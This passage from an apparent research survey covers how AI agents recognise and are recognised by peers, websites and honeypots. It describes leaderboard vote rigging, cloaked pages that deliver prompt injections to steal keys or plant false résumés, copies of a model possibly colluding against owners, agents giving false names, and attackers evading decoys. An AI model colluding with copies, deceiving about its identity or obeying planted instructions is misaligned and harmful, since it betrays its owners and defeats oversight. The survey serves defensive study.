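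Anonymisation improves the final answer if it prevents more harmful switches than useful ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it cut the rate at which agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, and the rate at which they switched from a wrong answer to a peer's right one by only 14.9%. Among copies of one model, an agent should at first be right and its peer wrong about as often as the reverse. Anonymisation would then help unless useful switches were more than 4.3 times as frequent as harmful ones without it (64.3 / 14.9).

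### Why deference was more common than self-bias

Choi, Zhu and Li report that deference was more common but don't test why. One possible cause is training that rewards assistants for answers people like. This training can teach a model to give way when someone disagrees, and a peer's objection may look much like a user's.

Deference could also be a reasonable habit applied in the wrong setting. The label is "peer", not "copy of you". If the agent assumes that a peer may be more capable or have other information, taking its answer seriously makes sense. This is a mistake only when the peer is a copy with the same abilities and the same question. Telling agents that their peers are copies of themselves could test this explanation.

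The result seems to conflict with *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, in which the label "self" raised scores, but the tasks differ. A judge scores finished work, while an agent in a debate has to decide whether to change its answer after learning that somebody disagrees. The disagreement may suggest that its answer is wrong. Labels can evidently bias a model in either direction, so an operator can't assume that a reviewer will rate its own work too highly.

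Labels that show authority can have a similar effect. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated companies in which agents based on ten different models reviewed an incident report. The person reporting the incident falsely blamed an outside supplier. The reviewers repeated the false claim in 1.7% of 120 runs when that person was an intern, and in 20.0% when it was a vice president with power over them. They also looked at less of the evidence when the vice president made the report.

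A smaller test of 48 runs, 12 in each condition, varied the person's title and their power over the reviewer separately. Power raised the rate of wrong conclusions by 25 percentage points, while the title alone didn't raise it. With so few runs, the effect of power isn't conclusive (p = 0.07), but it suggests that replacing "vice president" with a neutral title would help little if the reviewer can still see that the person has power over it.

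Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to require an independent check of the evidence before the report became official. The false claim didn't appear in any of 20 new runs on one model. This repair deals with the error itself, so it could also work where the reviewer needs to know who is speaking.

### What remains after an operator removes the labels

The debate experiment tested anonymisation under especially favourable conditions. All the agents ran on the same model, so their answers had the same style, and without labels an agent had little evidence of which answer was its own. In a pipeline of different models, the text still shows each model's writing habits after labels are removed. A draft may also name the model that wrote it, or its position in the conversation may reveal the author, since software often presents a model's earlier output as that model's own turn.

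An unaided judge makes poor use of most of these clues, so removing a name may work well against recognition. It would not prevent the guesses based on reputation that Bai and colleagues observed. If the judge can run a fingerprinting tool, the operator would also have to rewrite the text.

Public leaderboards that rely mainly on anonymity for protection can be manipulated. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker can identify the models and promote one of them. The attacker can ask any question, knows which models are on the leaderboard, and can collect sample replies from each model directly. A classifier trained on these samples only has to distinguish the promoted model's replies from all others.

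Recognising one target model is easier than identifying a model from a long list, but the classifier still needs a low rate of false alarms. If, for example, 1% of replies come from the target model, a classifier that recognises 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would be right about only 16% of the replies it flags. Most of the attacker's votes would then go to the wrong models.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how much such mistakes matter by simulating several vote-rigging strategies and hiding the models' identities from the attacker in some comparisons. Every strategy then raised the target's rank by less. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the comparisons, two strategies had no effect. Another, which used ratings calculated before the rigged votes, was less affected. A leaderboard that can't prevent identification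 can therefore still gain some protection by making it less reliable, but how much depends on the attacker's strategy.

### Shared weaknesses that need no recognition

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer may approve a bad draft even without recognising which model wrote it, because it may have the same gap in its knowledge or fail on the same prompt injection. If the insurer's writing model copies a malicious instruction from a customer's document into its draft, the reviewer is likely to be vulnerable to it too.

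A weakness shared by a panel of reviewers can greatly increase the share of errors that they all miss. Suppose three reviewers run on the same model and each misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same error only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Now suppose a weakness in the model makes all three miss the same 5% of errors, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but all three now miss about 5% of errors together, 50 times as many as with independent mistakes. Hiding the writer's name from the reviewers changes neither the individual nor the joint miss rate.

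Yang and colleagues call this problem *loss of independence*, and note that it can come from a shared prompt, search tool or poisoned source as well as a shared model. Ma and colleagues list, but didn't test, the related risk that two agents seem to independently confirm a claim they both got from the same place. Copies of one model could also recognise each other and collude against their operator, but Yang and colleagues warn that deliberate coordination can be hard to tell apart from the effects of shared causes like these.

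The survey also offers a useful way to separate the possible causes. It distinguishes failures that would happen anyway from those that interaction between agents makes worse or creates, and recommends removing the interaction to see whether the failure persists. An operator can test for recognition in much the same way:

1. Remove the names and role labels. If the reviewer's errors fall, the labels were causing some of them.
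2. Rewrite the draft in a neutral style without changing its content. If errors fall further, the reviewer was responding to the style, either because it recognised the author or because it found the wording familiar.
3. Replace the reviewer with an equally capable but unrelated model. If errors fall again, the original reviewer probably shared a weakness with the writer.

None of the studies of judges and debates described here ran all three comparisons on one pipeline, so how much of the harm comes from recognition is still unknown. The third step also has limits. The jailbreaks that Wu and colleagues tested often transferred between open-weight models, so a reviewer from another family may still share many of the writer's weaknesses.

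## How agents with rival owners use each other's identity

The models in the insurer's pipeline all worked for one company, but agents can also negotiate for different owners. Each owner then wants its agent to learn a lot about the other side and reveal little. If both agents run on the same model, each can predict the other's behaviour unusually well. Davidson and colleagues call the resulting dangers *mirror risks* and illustrate them with a legal dispute.

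Conflict-of-interest rules stop a human lawyer from representing opposing parties. But opposing parties could use the same AI model, which would be like hiring two copies of one lawyer, each knowing only its own client's secrets. If one copy recognised the other, it could simulate the other's response to an offer, or try to work out the other client's secrets from what that copy had said. The copies might also favour each other without telling their clients. Davidson and colleagues gave these risks as a reason to test self-recognition, but their experiments did not test whether recognition leads to these harms.

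### Inferring a secret by simulation

One way to work out a secret is to run the other side's model with different possible secrets and see which best explains its messages. If m is a message and s a possible secret, Bayes' rule gives

P(s | m) = P(m | s) × P(s) / Σ P(m | s′) × P(s′)

where the sum runs over all the possible secrets s′. Suppose a buyer's agent thinks that the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $80,000 or $100,000. The seller's agent opens at $120,000. The buyer's agent then runs the same model many times with each limit in its instructions. If the model opens at $120,000 in 10% of runs with the lower limit and 30% of runs with the higher one, the probability of the higher limit rises from 50% to 75%. Later messages can narrow it down further.

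This only works if the secret affects what the model writes. If the seller has fixed the opening price in advance, the offer is equally likely under both limits and the buyer learns nothing from it. The simulation also has to resemble the real agent. Two copies share their weights but not their system prompts, documents or tools, so the buyer has to guess the seller's.

A buyer's agent that can identify and run the seller's model can do the same calculation even if it isn't a copy of the seller's agent, so the first two mirror risks depend on identification in general rather than on self-recognition. The third risk, that copies will favour each other, requires a model to behave differently because its counterpart is a copy. Researchers have used economic games to test whether models do this.

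### Telling a model that it is playing against itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a *public goods game*, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Each game had two players and lasted 20 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and kept whatever it didn't contribute. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If C is a player's own contribution and T is the total, the player's payoff for the round is

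(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

Suppose one player contributes 8 points and the other 2. The pool grows from 10 to 16, and each player gets 8 back. The first player finishes with 10 points (2 kept + 8 returned) and the second with 16 (8 kept + 8 returned). Both would have finished with 16 if both had contributed everything, and with 10 if neither had contributed anything. A contributed point returns only 0.8 points to the player who gave it, so in a single round a selfish player should contribute nothing.

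GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3-235B. In one condition, the researchers told both players that they faced "another AI agent". In the other, they falsely told each player that its opponent was its own model, which they identified by name. They also instructed each player to prioritise collective welfare or to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for every combination of instructions in each condition.

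The table below shows how many more points per round each model contributed, on average, when the prompt gave the opponent the model's own name. Study 2 repeated Study 1 with reworded prompts.

| Model | Both cooperative, Study 1 | Both cooperative, Study 2 | Both selfish, Study 1 | Both selfish, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
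| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In Study 1, all four models contributed less when both players had cooperative instructions and more when both had selfish ones. Long and Teplica write at one point that all models contributed less in both cases, but this is probably a slip, because it contradicts their table and later conclusions.

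The main text and the appendix also give different versions of the selfish prompt that names the opponent. The main text's version includes the instruction to maximise one's own payoff, but the full version in the appendix does not. If the researchers used the appendix version, the "selfish" models in that condition were not told to maximise their own payoff, which could explain why they contributed more. The appendix does include the instruction in the prompts for Study 2, where the increase in contributions nearly disappeared for GPT-4o.

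In Study 2, the researchers also stopped asking the models for their reasoning and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name before every round. In Study 1, Sonnet 4 had sometimes commented on these repetitions, in one case pointing out that it was the seventh reminder. The repetition may have made it suspicious. Because all these changes were made at once, it is unclear which of them weakened the effect.

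Long and Teplica conclude that the effect persisted in Study 2 in a weaker form, but their full table gives this only limited support. Across the 36 combinations of model and instructions, the average size of the difference fell from 1.81 points to 0.41. The difference had the same direction in both studies in only 22 combinations, when 18 would be expected by chance. Several differences in Study 2 were still statistically significant, so the name probably had some effect, but its direction seems to depend on how the prompt is worded.

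An agent would therefore be gambling if it falsely claimed to be a copy of its opponent. Each extra point the opponent contributes gives the agent 0.8 points. At that rate, the change in GPT-4o's contributions under selfish instructions would be worth about 2.4 points per round to the agent in Study 1 and 0.1 in Study 2.

In Study 3, each model played against three real copies of itself. The multiplier stayed at 1.6, so with four players a contributed point returned only 0.4 points to its contributor. With cooperative instructions, naming the opponents raised Sonnet 4's contributions by up to 2.5 points and Llama 4's by up to 1.5, the opposite of what happened in Study 1. Qwen3 also contributed more, but only in the first five rounds. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed more, Llama 4 contributed less and Sonnet 4 didn't change significantly. GPT-4o showed no significant change under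 any instructions. Knowing that it faces copies can evidently change a model's behaviour, but an owner couldn't predict the change from these results.

### Why a model might cooperate with a copy

A model could cooperate with a copy for purely selfish reasons. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets 0. If the counterpart makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, the expected payoffs are

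cooperate: 3p

defect: p + 5(1 − p)

Cooperation then has a higher expected payoff if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Whether an agent should reason this way is controversial. Under *evidential decision theory*, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, but under *causal decision theory*, it should defect because its choice doesn't cause the other's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their counterpart was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When given a score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never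 at higher scores. The researchers collected only ten answers for each score, so the percentages are rough.

The models usually justified their choices as best for their own score and seldom mentioned collective welfare. Kundu and colleagues also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its counterpart to reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model. These results suggest that models cooperate with copies because they expect the copies to make the same choice, not out of loyalty.

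A rival could pretend to be similar to win another agent's cooperation, then defect. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. Models that read another model's reasoning also tended to rate it as highly similar to their own. A rival might therefore win cooperation without being a copy or knowing which model it faces.

Whether copies would keep cooperating against their owners' interests depends on their motives. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent that values a copy's success for its own sake should keep helping when their interests conflict, while one that helps because copies usually share its goals should stop. The first kind would be more dangerous to owners in a dispute. To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder built a simulated environment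 in which agents earn credits to pay for their upkeep and can choose tasks that also earn credits for another model. They found that different models cooperate for different reasons, but warn that changes in framing can alter a model's behaviour dramatically.

### Knowing what the other side wants

In a negotiation, an agent can learn about its counterpart's preferences without knowing which model the counterpart is. Research from 2026 suggests that agents often recognise these preferences but make poor use of them.

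Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each side's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). Giving the seller's agent the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss is less certain because it is less than twice its standard error, whereas the buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error.

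The seller's agent understood the information but used it to please the buyer, and seldom asked for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price that either side proposed than on how much the two sides cared about price. In a further test, both agents had to name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. Among informed agents, this didn't make the deals more efficient, and the share of negotiations ending without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

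Agents that infer preferences from conversation also tend to assume that the other side wants what they want. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over five issues and then asked a model to name the partner's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, they gave the same model preferences of its own and showed it the same transcripts. It was right 66.6% of the time when its preferences matched the partner's and 51.6% when they were reversed. Other models may behave differently, since all these answers came from one model.

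This tendency could weaken one of the mirror risks. A copy that represents the other side has the same habits but a different client, often with opposing interests. An agent may be misled if it considers what it would want itself rather than what it would do with the other side's instructions.

Stronger models can sometimes benefit from exact information about an opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated opponent whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. It measured the gap between each model's results and those of a strategy computed with full knowledge of the simulation. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 accurate probabilities for the hidden values closed only 1% of its gap, but revealing the values themselves closed the rest. Neither helped GPT-4o-mini much. Claude may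 also have gained where the car seller didn't because a price limit is easier to use than a list of priorities over ten terms.

### What a disclosure can cost

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an owner loses when their agent reveals their price limit. Liu built an opponent that, whenever an agent states the worst terms its owner would accept, offers exactly those terms and refuses to improve them. Liu scored each deal from 0 (the owner's limit) to 1 (the best deal an agent could reach without breaching its duties to the owner).

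A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but its score fell to 0.00 when Liu added one sentence stating its limit and changed nothing else. Adding such a sentence lowered the scores of two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, by 0.30 and 0.32. These figures cover only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and in which the model hadn't revealed its limit unprompted. Liu describes the opponent as harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know, so these losses are close to a worst case for open disclosure. An agent can also reveal its limit indirectly through its pattern of offers, which Liu didn't score.

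This risk depends heavily on which model the owner chooses. Across 17 open-weight models, the share of negotiations in which the agent revealed its limit ranged from 2% to 80%. Opponents' attempts to extract private information raised the average by only about one percentage point, so the agents mostly revealed their limits unprompted. A rival would gain little from identifying the model first, because it can wait to see whether any counterpart reveals its limit and then use that information. The owner can reduce the risk more by choosing a model that rarely reveals its limit than by hiding which model it chose.

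### What the model's name could add

A model's name could still be useful if it predicts how the model will bargain. Zhang and colleagues found that each model stayed in the same category of bargaining style against six kinds of simulated opponent. Some opened with an ambitious price and held to it, while others conceded quickly or accepted early. In the deals they reached, Claude Opus 4.6 captured about 70% of the available gain and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro about 52%. A rival that identified Doubao might reasonably hold out for longer. However, all the models used the same standard instructions, and an owner could change its agent's style with different ones.

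Models also differ in how often they cooperate and keep their promises. In a group game described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude cooperated 100% of the time when playing with copies of itself, compared with 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. When the models could communicate, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, a far higher rate than any other model. A counterpart that knew this would have reason to trust Qwen's promises less. But this behaviour may not carry over to other games. In Long and Teplica's Study 3, Qwen3 eventually contributed about 8 of its 10 points per round under cooperative instructions.

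None of these four negotiation studies gave an agent the name of its counterpart's model. Li and colleagues came closest by labelling the partner as senior or junior. The label didn't change how often the model identified the partner's top priority, but the senior label raised its estimate of the partner's walk-away point by about one point out of 100. The games do vary the information a model has about its counterpart's identity, but mainly whether the counterpart is a copy of the model or similar to it, not which rival model it is.

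A direct test would run the same negotiations with the agent given the other model's correct name, a wrong name or no name, and compare the prices. If the correct name led to better prices for the agent than the wrong one, the agent would be using knowledge of the other model.

### Influence without identification

An agent can also change its behaviour in response to its counterpart without identifying it. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues studied agents that abandon their assigned role and mirror the other side. An agent bargaining for a buyer might, for example, begin to argue for the seller. In more than 2,500 conversations between agents, this happened up to 70% of the time, depending on the model and the type of task. Advanced reasoning models still did it 32.8% of the time, and more reasoning effort didn't lower that rate.

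Echoing tended to appear in longer conversations, after an agent had taken about seven turns. Requiring structured responses at certain points reduced it to 9%. An owner could mistake echoing for a mirror risk, since in both cases its agent starts to favour the other side. But hiding the counterpart's identity wouldn't prevent echoing, because the agent is responding to the conversation itself.

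## Websites and servers that recognise AI agents

An agent that shops or does research for its owner spends much of its time on websites rather than in conversation with other agents. A server can recognise such an agent without reading anything its model has written. It can examine each request before choosing which page to send back. It can use four broad kinds of evidence: the visitor's declared identity, its browser, its network connection and its behaviour on the page.

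Websites can most easily recognise AI agents that identify themselves. Every browser sends a label with its requests, and some AI companies publish the labels and network addresses their agents use so that websites can recognise them. This only works for agents whose operators want them to be recognised, since others can send the label of an ordinary browser.

A browser also reveals facts about the machine it runs on, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and an agent's automation software can add identifiable traits. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested how well such traits identify a visitor. Seven browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a website built for the study. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish the agents from one another and from the students. Classifiers that used only browser traits reached an F1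 score of 0.82. Three of the agents were hard to separate because they showed identical traits when they ran on the same computer. Skyvern, an open-source agent, replaces some of its real traits with false ones, but it was distinguishable from the other agents because it reported the same false screen size and time zone on both Mac and Linux.

Behaviour distinguished agents from students much more reliably, with an F1 of 0.999. The students typed unevenly and moved the mouse in continuous paths. The agents pasted their text or typed it within milliseconds, and their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with a keyboard shortcut that Macs don't use.

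But these habits vary with the task. When Wang and colleagues tested the behaviour classifier on a task it hadn't seen in training, its F1 fell to 0.63–0.80. Adding browser traits raised it to 0.93–0.97, but the locally run agents used the same few computers for all three tasks, so the classifier may partly have recognised the computers. The test was also closed-set, meaning it included only agents the classifier had been trained to recognise.

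In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added network traits, such as the timing of requests and the settings a browser proposes when it opens an encrypted connection. They ran six agent products 30 times each on one website. Three of the six used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so any differences among those three came from the software around it. Some network traits revealed only the type of machine an agent ran on. The products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost alike at the network level, but their behaviour on the page told them apart. Using all the evidence, the classifier made no mistakes, even though every agent had followed the same instructions on the same pages. After only three requests, its F1 was just over 0.6, so a server that must decide at the start of a visit will make many more errors.

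Tools that websites already use seem to work less well. Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and sent all seven agents to the site. The controls completely stopped only Manus, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare. The other six finished their tasks.

### Cloaking

A server that recognises an agent can send it a different page from the one people see. This practice, called *cloaking*, is older than AI agents. Some websites showed search engines a page full of popular keywords to improve their ranking, and some fraudulent sites show security scanners a harmless page while showing victims the fraudulent one. Website owners also use cloaking defensively, and Kang and colleagues note that some already serve misleading content to bots they detect.

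Cloaking is hard to discover because people usually check a page by opening the same address in an ordinary browser, and the server sends them a harmless version. A security scanner may get the harmless version too. The agent's report may not raise suspicion either, since an attacker can have the agent finish the owner's task as well as the hidden one. The best evidence would be a saved copy of what the agent received, which the owner could compare with the public page.

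*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) calls the result a "parallel-poisoned web" and demonstrates it on a small scale. Zychlinski, who works at the software security company JFrog, built an internal website with a page of technical documentation. The server showed people the documentation, but when it recognised an agent, it sent a page with a request for the agent to authenticate itself using a secret key stored on the user's machine. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, and the attack succeeded whether Cursor ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

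The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so "all cases" could mean only a few. It tested only one agent product and didn't measure how often the server mistook a person for an agent or missed an agent. It also didn't compare cloaking with an attack that showed the same request to every visitor. Cursor might have handed over the key just as often in that case. If so, cloaking would help a hostile page stay online for longer by concealing it, but wouldn't raise the success rate on each visit. Zychlinski left the question of how common cloaking is to future work.

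A second demonstration, SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), used false information instead of a hidden request. SPLX, a company that sells AI security products, published five invented résumés and asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to score the candidates. For one candidate, the server gave AI visitors a version with grander titles and more leadership experience. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés people saw, she scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates scored the same both times, which suggests the altered résumé caused the jump, although SPLX published only one ranking for each condition.

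The altered résumé contained no instructions to the model, so a filter for prompt injections would have found nothing. An employer who checked the candidate's page would have seen the modest version and might have assumed Atlas had judged it generously.

Neither demonstration depended on knowing which model the agent used. A visitor's declared label is often enough to show that it is an AI. Zychlinski suggests that an attacker could also identify the model with a tool such as LLMmap and choose an attack to suit it, but didn't test this.

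### How common hostile pages are

The largest count so far covers hidden instructions in general rather than cloaking. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed about 15,300 prompt injections, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. A small set of reusable templates accounted for 95% of them, so most of the people responsible probably copied text rather than designing their own attacks.

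Researchers can't use this figure to estimate how common cloaking is. Common Crawl collects pages with its own crawler, and a site that shows its instructions only to recognised AI agents may send that crawler the harmless page. The count also doesn't equal the number of attacks on users, because earlier reports describe websites that plant instructions to confuse, restrict or detect unwanted agents. To measure cloaking, researchers would have to visit the same addresses as an agent and as a person, compare the pages, and discard harmless differences such as changing advertisements.

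### Decoys for AI intruders

Defenders can also use the ability to recognise AI agents against those that break into computers. One place to do this is a *honeypot*, a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to be there, mistaking a human intruder for an AI does less harm than on a shop's website, where it could turn away a customer.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers to find out how many intruders were AI agents. They planted text on the servers that a language model might obey but an ordinary attack script would ignore. They also timed the replies, because their own test agents, running on GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. An intruder that followed the planted text at that speed was probably an AI agent.

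In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of them from possible AI agents. One of the eight often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests.

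Nobody knows which intruders were really AI agents, so neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate can be calculated from these figures. With so few detections, even a tiny error rate matters. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would have produced about eight detections in the first three months even if no AI agents were present. The decoys would also have missed any agent that ignored the planted text.

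Models have since become more suspicious of such text. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues planted a request for the model's name in a decoy and ran 30 attacks on it with five recent models. No model gave its true name, and all five identified the text as a prompt injection. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent then called the machine a honeypot or trap. The agents still responded to the request 27 times, with empty messages or false names. Planted text may therefore still reveal that an intruder is an AI, but it also warns the intruder's operator.

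The researchers' own decoys ask for the model's name as an ordinary requirement of using the service. In the same comparison, this produced the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the requirement as hostile during the attack. In the main tests, which covered 15 models and seven kinds of attack, agents often gave several names, many of them those of retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same 2024 release of Claude. The first name given was correct in 76% of runs. Excluding a list of common false names and taking the first remaining name raised this to 89%.

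When an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models. This comparison alone identified the model in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and the test. Combining it with the names gave 90% to 92% accuracy on the two decoys that collected writing. With a separate decoy, the researchers identified the harness in 92% of runs from how it did routine work such as dealing with slow replies.

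An attacker can tell an agent to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models this instruction, the agents complied in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The agents' writing was still enough to identify the right model in 77% of runs, though in an easier test with one kind of attack. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by ignoring any name for which they had no writing samples. But all three false names belonged to models outside their collection, so an attacker who chose a name inside it would get past this fix.

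Every attacker in these tests was an AI agent, so the tests don't show how often the method would mistake a human intruder or a script for an AI model. The same applies to Trace, a tool that identifies a model's family from the commands an intruder types. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identifies the right family in 98% of sessions. Its developers tested it on seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario.

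### Delaying intruders, and intruders that avoid decoys

A decoy can also waste an intruder's time. *Honeyval* (2026) compared decoy web applications run by language models with one that followed fixed rules. Most attacking agents spent longer in the model-run decoys, and on average the decoys cost less to run than the attacks did. But an agent can write a short program that sends many requests at once, and the decoy's operator has to pay for a separate model call to answer each one. An attacker who noticed this could make the decoy cost more to run than the attack.

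Some defences do more than delay an attacking agent. Pasquini and colleagues describe their earlier system, Mantis, which plants instructions to make the agent sabotage its own work. In one mode, it leads the agent to compromise the attacker's machine. They consider such methods unsuitable for general use because they can amount to hacking back.

Attacking agents can learn to recognise decoys in turn. One called Rouxii correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed typical clues, compared with 19% without the list. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes agents that screen machines before connecting and leave if they later become suspicious. An overcautious agent will also pass over real targets, so *Honeyval* measured how often agents mistook a genuine application for a decoy. That is the attacker's false-positive rate,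 and it doesn't show how often a defender would mistake a person for an AI.

### Why hiding agents and exposing them both have costs

Zychlinski advises developers of honest agents to vary the agents' browser traits so that they blend in with human visitors. A cloaking site would then have trouble deciding when to show its hidden page. But a site that wants to stop automated ticket buying or the testing of stolen passwords would also find agents harder to recognise, because a hostile agent can run the same software. Wang and colleagues found that the seven agents they tested in 2026 made little effort to avoid detection. They expect this to change, and detection to become harder as agents imitate human typing and mouse movements.

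Being easy to recognise is also a disadvantage for honest agents. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers, which collect pages for AI companies, by default in July 2025. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked these crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. Site owners had an economic reason to block them. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler read 1,700 and Anthropic's read 73,000.

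A developer whose agent identifies itself risks having it blocked, as happened to Manus, while rival agents that do not identify themselves get through. Cryptographic signatures on an agent's requests can stop others from impersonating it, but a hostile site can also read the signature and use it to decide which page to send.

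## Hiding a model's identity

Developers can change an agent's browser traits without affecting how well it works. A model's replies are harder to disguise, because the wording and content that identify the model are also what users want from it. An operator can still suppress the most revealing replies, have another model rewrite them, give the model a false name or character, or switch models from one request to the next. The experiments described below measured how well such defences prevent identification, but not whether they prevent attacks.

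### Blocking or replacing revealing replies

An operator who knows a fingerprinting tool's questions could refuse to answer them. Pasquini and colleagues warn that a list of forbidden questions would be easy to get around, because an attacker can reword the questions or train the tool on similar ones. They therefore designed a defence that checks the model's replies instead, and it worked better in their tests.

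The defence replaces two types of reply that are especially useful to LLMmap: those that mention a model or its maker, even by part of a name, and refusals, which it recognises from a list of common phrases. In one version, the substitute is always the same short refusal. In the other, the defence picks one of the study's 42 models at random and sends that model's answer.

Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Substituting a randomly chosen model's answer was more effective than giving a fixed refusal, probably because it gives the classifier false evidence instead of only removing evidence. But the defence only works while the attacker keeps asking the same types of question. When the researchers replaced the questions that elicit names and refusals with other types, LLMmap recovered most of the lost accuracy.

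An operator could block more types of reply, but this would quickly make the service less useful. LLMmap also identifies models by their answers to ethical and political questions, and safety training strongly influences those answers. To hide them, the model would have to avoid the subjects its developers had worked hardest to make it handle responsibly.

Even the version that Pasquini and colleagues tested would probably cause problems. A check for makers' names would catch an answer about Google's share price, and a check for model names could catch a mention of the Greek letter phi, because Microsoft has a model called Phi. Replacing refusals could also be dangerous, since a randomly chosen model with weaker safety training might answer a harmful request that the original model had refused. The researchers didn't measure how often either problem would occur.

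Blocking does not help against ordinary questions, and LLMmap could also identify models with 90% accuracy by asking enough of them. A summary of a paragraph, for example, reflects the model's tendencies in what to keep, how much to write and which words to use. An attacker can choose new everyday requests for each target and train the tool on them, so the operator could not reliably tell these requests from an honest user's. But each one reveals less than a specialised question, so limiting the number of requests would still make identification harder.

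Pasquini and colleagues contrast language models with operating systems. Developers could in theory standardise the technical details that Nmap examines to identify an operating system, without changing what the system does for users. Language models differ in the answers themselves, so the researchers doubt that any practical defence could completely hide a model's identity and keep the model useful.

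### Filters that services already use

Many services already filter questions for other reasons. Li and colleagues tested whether such filters would stop the questions that three fingerprinting tools send. They used a filter from Meta that detects prompt injection and two from OpenAI, one for jailbreaks and one for off-topic questions. The table below shows how many questions each filter rejected.

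| Filter | LLMmap | ZeroPrint | AdaptPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Jailbreak | 4 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Off-topic questions | 133 of 144 | 112 of 180 | 3 of 54 |

The totals in the last row are larger because the researchers checked each tool's questions against 18 simulated services. The off-topic filter rejected 92% of LLMmap's questions, so on average fewer than one of its eight questions would have reached the model. A specialised service can therefore use such a filter as a simple obstacle to tools with fixed questions, but a general assistant can't because it has to accept questions on almost any subject.

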